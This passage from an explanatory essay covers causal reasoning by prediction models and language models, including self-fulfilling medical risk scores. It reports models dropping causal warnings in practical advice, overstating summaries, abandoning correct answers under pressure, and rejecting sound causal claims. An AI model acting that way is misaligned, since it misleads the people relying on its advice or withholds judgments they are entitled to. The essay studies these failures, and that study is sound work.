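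The models were fairly well calibrated. Each gave ranges that should contain the reported result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, 65% of the time. Wider ranges also tended to go with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict. The forecasts were much closer to the right size than GPT-4's had been. A line fitted to GPT-6 Astra's forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal.

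Good calibration in economics may not carry over to other fields. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models and human experts could predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts got about 20% right, and some models did slightly better. But the experts got 80% right on questions they considered clearly predictable and 5% on those they considered unpredictable, whereas the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

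### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Often there are no experimental results to compare a simulation with, so researchers check whether the simulated answers resemble those of real people. This can be misleading. Suppose people rate their belief in climate change at 60 out of 100 on average, and at 63 after reading a message. A simulation that gives 60 in both cases is off by at most 3 points but misses the effect of the message. One that gives 50 and 53 is off by 10 points on both averages but gets the effect right, because the errors cancel.

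In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy in the same simulations. They used an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries that compared 11 climate interventions, such as telling people about the scientific consensus or having them write a letter to future generations. A language model received each participant's profile and the text of the intervention they were given, if any, then predicted their belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to do a task that would get trees planted.

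Countries where the simulated answers were more realistic did not reliably have more accurate estimated effects. The correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included the real answers of six similar participants from the same country and experimental group, but this prompt made the estimated effects less accurate than the basic prompt did in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt that told the model to work through the person's values and beliefs before answering made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of the nine combinations, but someone choosing prompts only for realism would not have consistently picked it.

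The simulated people were also too consistent. Belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini with the basic prompt, and at 0.75 with the prompt about values and beliefs. The model seems to have partly inferred what people would do from what they would say.

Li and Ji's most striking comparison is less informative. With the basic prompt, the language models' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the error of two simple regression methods (4.3 to 4.4 points). But Li and Ji had trained a separate regression for each experimental group on 80% of its participants, including those who received the interventions. The regressions were in effect given the trial's results, which aren't available before it is run. With the prompt about values and beliefs, the language models' error fell to between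 5.4 and 5.8 points, which is fairly close for models that were given no participants' answers. Part of the error is unavoidable because each group had only about 80 people in each country. If answers have an SD of 25 points, chance alone would typically move a measured effect by about 3 points.

The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and are now old, so these errors are weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra would do. The lesson about realism holds regardless of the regressions or the models' age. To find out whether a simulation gets effects right, researchers have to compare them with the effects found in experiments.

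### Using a forecast that may be wrong

A forecast can be useful even if no one is sure it is right. Researchers who can test only three of twenty messages could use forecasts to choose the three. A bad forecast would waste some of their effort, but the trial would still measure the effects of the three messages.

Language models can also make a trial more precise without biasing it. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, have a model predict each participant's outcome with and without treatment, using material that ordinary statistical methods handle poorly, such as written survey answers. To estimate the average outcome under treatment, they start with a standard estimator and add this term for each person:

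(1 − T/e) × (prediction − average prediction for people with the same recorded traits) × ω

Here T is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and e is the probability of treatment. If half the participants are treated, the first factor is −1 for treated people and +1 for untreated people. Because treatment is assigned at random, the term averages to zero however wrong the prediction is. The weight ω is larger when predictions track real outcomes closely and zero when they are uninformative. When Ruan and colleagues reanalyzed a trial of mobile apps for depression, the method gave narrower margins of error than the alternatives.

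These uses are safe because a trial follows or is already under way. Vivalt also suggests using forecasts to inform policy when no trial is available. In that case, it matters how the model arrives at its forecasts.

### Forecasting by analogy

A forecaster who knows of ten trials in which text-message reminders raised vaccination by 2 or 3 points can predict the result of an eleventh without knowing why reminders work. The forecaster recalls the earlier effects and infers that they will carry over to the new population, which is often reasonable. The results of Ashokkumar and colleagues and of Vivalt are consistent with the models doing only this.

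Forecasting by analogy should work well for trials that resemble earlier ones, and Vivalt's sample probably overrepresents them. Vivalt's procedure generated 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 matched a reported result closely enough and passed the other checks. Vivalt also warns that well-documented trials may be the easiest to forecast. The track record therefore supports relying on a forecast for another well-documented economic program of a familiar kind, but it is much weaker support for a forecast about an intervention unlike any that researchers have tried. Hullman and colleagues make the same point about simulated participants, whose agreement with people in some studies can't rule out systematic errors in others.

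A model can also have a low average error and still fail completely on unusual cases. Suppose one is off by 0.05 SD in each of 20 ordinary trials and forecasts +0.2 SD in one unusual trial where the effect is −0.2 SD. Its mean squared error would be (20 × 0.0025 + 0.16)/21 = 0.01, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's.

### A test that would tell the difference

*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) proposes a useful first check, comparing a model's forecasts for 7,207 registered medical trials with reference forecasts made without information about the intervention. Much of a trial's result may be predictable from the disease, the patients and the outcome measured, so only accuracy beyond the reference can come from information about the treatment. Language models showed some of this additional accuracy, with a modest score of 0.20. Their 90% ranges were also too narrow,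 containing only 58% to 70% of results. The check would catch a model that ignores the drug, but a model could pass it by analogy with similar drugs.

Li and Ji came closer to testing for a causal model by rewriting three of the climate interventions to argue the opposite case. GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but its forecasts for tree planting did not move consistently. No real participants received the rewritten texts, so their true effects are unknown.

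A stronger test would use pairs of new trials that look alike but should have different results because of how the intervention works. In the drug example, suppose the drug helps only by correcting a blood marker. One trial would enroll ordinary patients, and the other patients who already take a different medicine that keeps the marker normal. Someone reasoning from past trials of the drug would forecast an effect of about 12.5 points in both, while someone who used the mechanism would forecast 12.5 points in the first and none in the second. The trial plans should describe the patients and the drug but not explain what the mechanism implies, and the models should give their forecasts before the trials begin.

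Researchers would then compare the difference between the two forecasts with the difference between the two results. As with the paired questions about causal graphs, they would also need control pairs in which only a superficial detail changes. Drug trials would be slow and expensive, but survey experiments are cheap, and researchers could easily start by showing real people Li and Ji's rewritten messages. A model that kept forecasting the usual effect in the unusual trials would be relying on analogy. If a model instead predicted the differences across many kinds of intervention, including ones with no close precedent, it would have to contain some information about why interventions work.

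## What happens when systems imply causal knowledge they lack?

A hospital that asks a language model to forecast a trial knows it is asking about an effect, but people also infer effects from answers about something else. Doctors who use a risk score to decide whom to treat are using it as a claim about the effect of treatment. A language model's advice can also rest on a correlation that isn't stated in the answer.

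### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

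Another method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. The rule correctly predicted outcomes under the usual care, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

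The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must also have learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew ways to correct this pattern, but they couldn't read the networks to look for others like it. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, a network might rate them as low-risk. The researchers therefore decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix it by changing one number.

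Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 versus 0.843). The model again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these other two conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care.

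A readable model helps only if someone notices that a pattern is suspicious. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous for a pneumonia patient, but they might not question a misleading pattern that seemed plausible. Repairing the model also requires a causal judgment, because the records don't show how much asthma would raise the risk of a patient sent home. Not every user needs the repair. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which only needs a forecast.

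### When a harmful policy makes a model more accurate

The asthma rule would have become less accurate if hospitals had acted on it, because more asthma patients would have died. Other predictions become more accurate when people act on them, even if patients do worse.

Suppose the hospital in the drug example has been giving the drug to everyone and wants to use less of it. Its model, which uses only severity, predicts that 85% of mild patients and 60% of severe patients will recover. The hospital reserves the drug for mild patients because they have the better forecast. Severe patients now go without it, and only 40% of them recover.

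For a model that only sorts patients into two groups, AUC is the average of two shares: the share of recovered patients who were in the group with the better forecast, and the share of the others who were in the group with the worse one. When everyone gets the drug, 425 of the 725 patients who recover are mild and 200 of the 275 who don't are severe, so the AUC is (0.586 + 0.727)/2, or about 0.66. These are the results for four policies, with 500 severe and 500 mild patients:

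| Who gets the drug | Patients who recover | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 725 | 0.66 |
| No one | 600 | 0.71 |
| Mild patients only | 625 | 0.74 |
| Severe patients only | 700 | 0.62 |

Under the new policy, 100 fewer patients recover, but the model's AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.74. Withholding the drug from severe patients widens the gap in recovery rates between the two groups, which makes it easier to predict who will recover. Staff who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

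van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. They considered a model with one yes-or-no feature, at a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment never makes any group worse off and the hospital gives it to patients with the better forecast, the AUC can't fall. This holds however accurate the model was to begin with.

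A rising AUC doesn't always mean harm, though. If the hospital had previously given the drug to no one, treating the mild patients would have added 25 recoveries and raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.74. Treating the severe patients instead would have added 100 recoveries but lowered the AUC to 0.62, and the hospital might then have abandoned a useful model. Interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing whom the hospital treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

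Calibration is a better warning sign. A model is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the patients to whom it gives a 60% chance of recovery recover. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it did not change any group's average outcome. Either the hospital treated each group as before, or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. In the drug example, the model gives severe patients a 60% chance of recovery but only 40% recover, and this 20-point gap equals the harm done. If the change in treatment had helped, more patients would have recovered than the model predicted.

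But the usual response to a miscalibrated model is to update it on recent records. The updated model would forecast 40% for severe patients and be calibrated again. Doctors who took a poor forecast as a reason not to treat would then have an even stronger reason to withhold the drug.

### Whether this has happened to patients

van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. It keeps the therapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest, and these have slow-growing tumors. Fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center treats the patients who gain nothing and stops treating those who would benefit. In simulations, the researchers found harm combined with a rising AUC even when treatment effects were moderate and similar across groups.

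*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another hypothetical case, in which a hospital refuses ECMO (a treatment that oxygenates the blood outside the body) to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. The article's example is a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Once the rule excludes such patients, their survival may get worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, nobody will notice, because the hospital's records no longer include any transplant patients who received it.

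Doctors do use forecasts this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scores for small-cell lung cancer that are meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. That alone doesn't show harm, since treatment may be futile for those patients. The near miss, proofs, simulations and hypothetical cases in these works show that a deployed model could harm patients without its accuracy revealing it, but not how often that happens. Direct evidence is hard to collect because when a patient dies after doctors withhold treatment, the prediction looks correct.

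*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient because of a prediction that the patient will die, and the patient would have died anyway, the prediction was right but still changed how the patient died. In the records, this death looks the same as one that treatment would have prevented.

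One reply is that doctors' own judgments of futility are self-fulfilling too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. AI predictions might then be no worse than human ones in this respect. This seems right as long as such patients exist. Doctors disagree, so some patients with a poor forecast still get treated, and their results can show that the forecast was wrong. If many hospitals applied the same model with the same cutoff, far fewer of these patients would be treated.

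### Advice that leaves out the doubt

Language models can score well on formal causal questions and still omit causal warnings from practical advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (June 2026), by Hiroshi Okumura, tested this with six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. In one, consultants wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI tools, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time. Each scenario had an academic prompt, which asked whether the data showed that AI caused the change, and a practical prompt, which asked for help with a management decision.

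Each model answered every prompt ten times. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation. After another round of practical answers, Okumura asked the models: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." These are the shares of cautious answers:

| Model | Academic prompts | Practical prompts | After reconsidering |
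|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Depending on the model, 71.4% to 100% of the answers that were not cautious at first became cautious. Okumura concludes that the models can recognize causal problems but that a request for practical help suppresses the warning.

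The drop is less clear than the percentages make it look, because the two versions didn't contain the same information. Although the paper describes their statistical content as identical, its appendix shows that five of the six practical prompts left out the data. In one, a supervisor has ordered the whole department to adopt AI, and the user asks how to draw up a plan. A model is unlikely to warn that a correlation may be misleading if the prompt doesn't mention one.

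The scenario about faster report-writing was the only one whose practical version repeated the figure, and it produced 34 of the 35 cautious answers to practical prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 were cautious all ten times, as they were with academic prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was cautious four times. That prompt also included an open question, "How should we judge this?", so it's unclear from this experiment whether the figure or the wording made the difference.

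A recommendation also need not be a causal claim. Suppose a pilot of an AI tool costs $10,000 and the tool would save $100,000 if it works. The pilot is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%, so an adviser can recommend it while doubting that the tool works. The objection applies well to the prompts about the supervisor's order and about where to start with AI agents. It applies less well to the requests for help explaining the expected benefits to an investment committee or persuading a board that AI makes decisions more efficient, because answers to those do assert effects. A board should hear that the effects are uncertain.

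Six scenarios from one field, all in Japanese, are also a narrow basis for general conclusions. Repeating each prompt ten times shows how consistent a model is but adds no new situations. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own, although Okumura's blind scores agreed with it on 90% of a sample of 50. The study is good evidence that these models often omit causal warnings when someone asks for help carrying out a plan, but weak evidence that they would ignore a doubtful correlation the user had shown them.

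### Summaries that widen a claim

Unsupported causal claims can also arise when a language model summarizes research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broader conclusion: claims about a whole category of people instead of the participants, results in the present tense instead of the past, and recommendations. These are the shares of medical abstracts and their summaries with at least one:

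| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The researchers also had expert summaries of 100 full medical articles. For these articles, the odds of a broader conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the language models' summaries as in the experts'.

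The study measured how widely a claim applied, not whether it was causal, and a broader claim can be true. But some of the changes presented associations as effects. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". A woman who read only the summary could not tell that the diabetes researchers had observed these habits without changing them.

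Stating a true causal claim too broadly can also do harm. If a summary of the drug trial left out the mix of severe and mild cases, the second hospital could not adjust the result to its own patients. All ten models are now old, so the percentages are poor estimates for current systems.

### Seeing effects that the evidence does not show

Models can also infer an effect from data that show none. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 (ineffective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

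The researchers counted any rating above zero as an illusion, which is too strict. The lists had only 20 to 100 patients. Even if 10 of 25 treated patients and 10 of 25 untreated patients recovered, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about −27 to +27 percentage points. Some lists were about established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, which a well-informed reader would expect to work. The paper also describes the scale as 1 to 100, which may have made the models less likely to answer 0. But none of this explains an average of 76, and ratings were no lower for invented treatments than for real ones.

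People are also prone to this illusion, but Carro and colleagues didn't test them. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people and found that models inferred unsupported relationships more often. In tasks about communities and investments, the models tended to treat more evidence as stronger evidence. They also made stronger causal claims about ambiguous stories in which events happened close together.

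### When to withhold judgment

A model that rejected every causal claim would never mistake a correlation for causation, but it would be useless because it would also reject sound claims. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for both errors. Its 5,147 cases include sound evidence, such as randomized trials and natural experiments, and traps, such as confounding and survivorship bias.

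To earn credit for withholding judgment, a model must identify the problem, state what missing information would resolve it, and not endorse the claim until someone supplies that information. Suppose golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores but are also more experienced. A good answer would include a request for the scores of equally skilled golfers using different balls, because "more research is needed" would not be enough.

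On a balanced set of 100 cases, the models were very good at rejecting bad claims but varied widely in accepting good ones:

| Model | Bad claims rejected | Good claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 96% | 40% |

Rejecting a good claim can do harm. In the running example, if an adviser dismissed the drug trial and the hospital gave no one the drug, 125 fewer patients in every 1,000 would recover. If the adviser refused to judge, the hospital would still have to decide whether to give patients the drug. When the evidence leaves the effect uncertain, a range of possible effects is often more useful than a refusal. Okumura's scenarios can't reveal wrongly rejected claims, since none contained evidence that justified a causal claim.

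Asking a model to reconsider can also lead it to abandon a correct answer. Geng and colleagues pressured models to change their answers in 304 cases. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers, GPT-4 Turbo 37.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 75.2%. Okumura's request was gentler and more specific, but it might also have led the models to doubt a well-run trial.

A model can also warn of a flaw in its text and still draw an unsound conclusion. In a set of 1,000 cases, five models identified the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they identified it and still gave a final answer that ignored it. This is hard to reconcile with another result from the same benchmark, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 was misled by an association in only 1.5% of 1,360 cases. The size of the problem evidently depends on the cases and the scoring. Both results are for older models.

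### Stating sources and adding a reviewer

A language model could state whether each causal claim comes from a trial, an analysis of records, or its own inference. The hospital would then know what to check, such as who took part in a trial or what might have confounded an analysis of records. The case for this remedy rests mostly on argument so far, and the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied show how it could fail. A model that changes "was associated with" to "lowers" might also misdescribe its source, so staff would have to read the study itself.

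Okumura suggests having one AI agent write a proposal and another check its causal reasoning, but did not test this. Chang and Geng (2026) provide some evidence for such a review in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*. They collected cases in which a misleading association had led models to a wrong answer, and gave the models a critique of their causal reasoning that pointed out, for example, a confounder they had overlooked. GPT-4 Turbo then corrected 90.5% of its mistakes, compared with 31.4% when the feedback concerned only the outcome. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 77.6% and 24.5%. Four other models already corrected most of their mistakes without the critique, and with it they improved little or did worse.

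The main experiment applied the critique only to answers that the researchers knew were wrong. A hospital wouldn't know which answers were wrong, so its reviewer would have to examine correct ones too. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong in 170 of the 1,360 cases, and the critique would fix about 154 of those answers. If the reviewer also caused the model to abandon more than 13% of its 1,190 correct answers, it would introduce more errors than it fixed. Chang and Geng report that critiques written without access to the correct answer can work, but also that authoritative critiques made some weaker models worse overall. A hospital should therefore test a reviewer on sound claims as well as faulty ones.

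### Trials of the deployed system

Unlike these checks, a randomized trial of the system can show whether patients do better when their doctors use it. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which randomly assigns doctors or other caregivers to work with or without access to the model. The researchers then compare the average outcomes of the two groups' patients, regardless of whether the model's AUC went up or down. Randomizing individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who sees forecasts for some patients may start treating the others differently.

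Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance, a measure that would not reveal the harm in the drug example.

That harm would be fairly easy to detect in a trial. Recovery would be 72.5% without the model and 62.5% with it, and about 350 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of finding the difference. In practice the trial would need more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If the policy harmed a group one tenth as large, the average difference would be 1 percentage point, and the trial would need about a hundred times as many patients. Researchers should therefore name in advance the groups whose treatment the model is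 likely to change, such as severely ill patients, and look at their outcomes separately.

A trial also tests the system only as people used it at the time, so a major update may require a new trial. Starting with a model suited to the decision is better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment option. Such a model would immediately show the hospital that severe patients stood to lose most without the drug, though its predictions would still depend on causal assumptions.

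Researchers can run trials of language models' advice too. Okumura cites one with 758 consultants, in which using AI on a task beyond its abilities lowered the quality of their judgments by 19 percentage points. That trial did not examine whether missing causal warnings caused the drop. A hospital could randomly give some wards a standard AI adviser and others one with a causal reviewer, then compare how many patients recover. The comparison would reflect both harm from bad advice and useful treatments missed because the adviser was too cautious.
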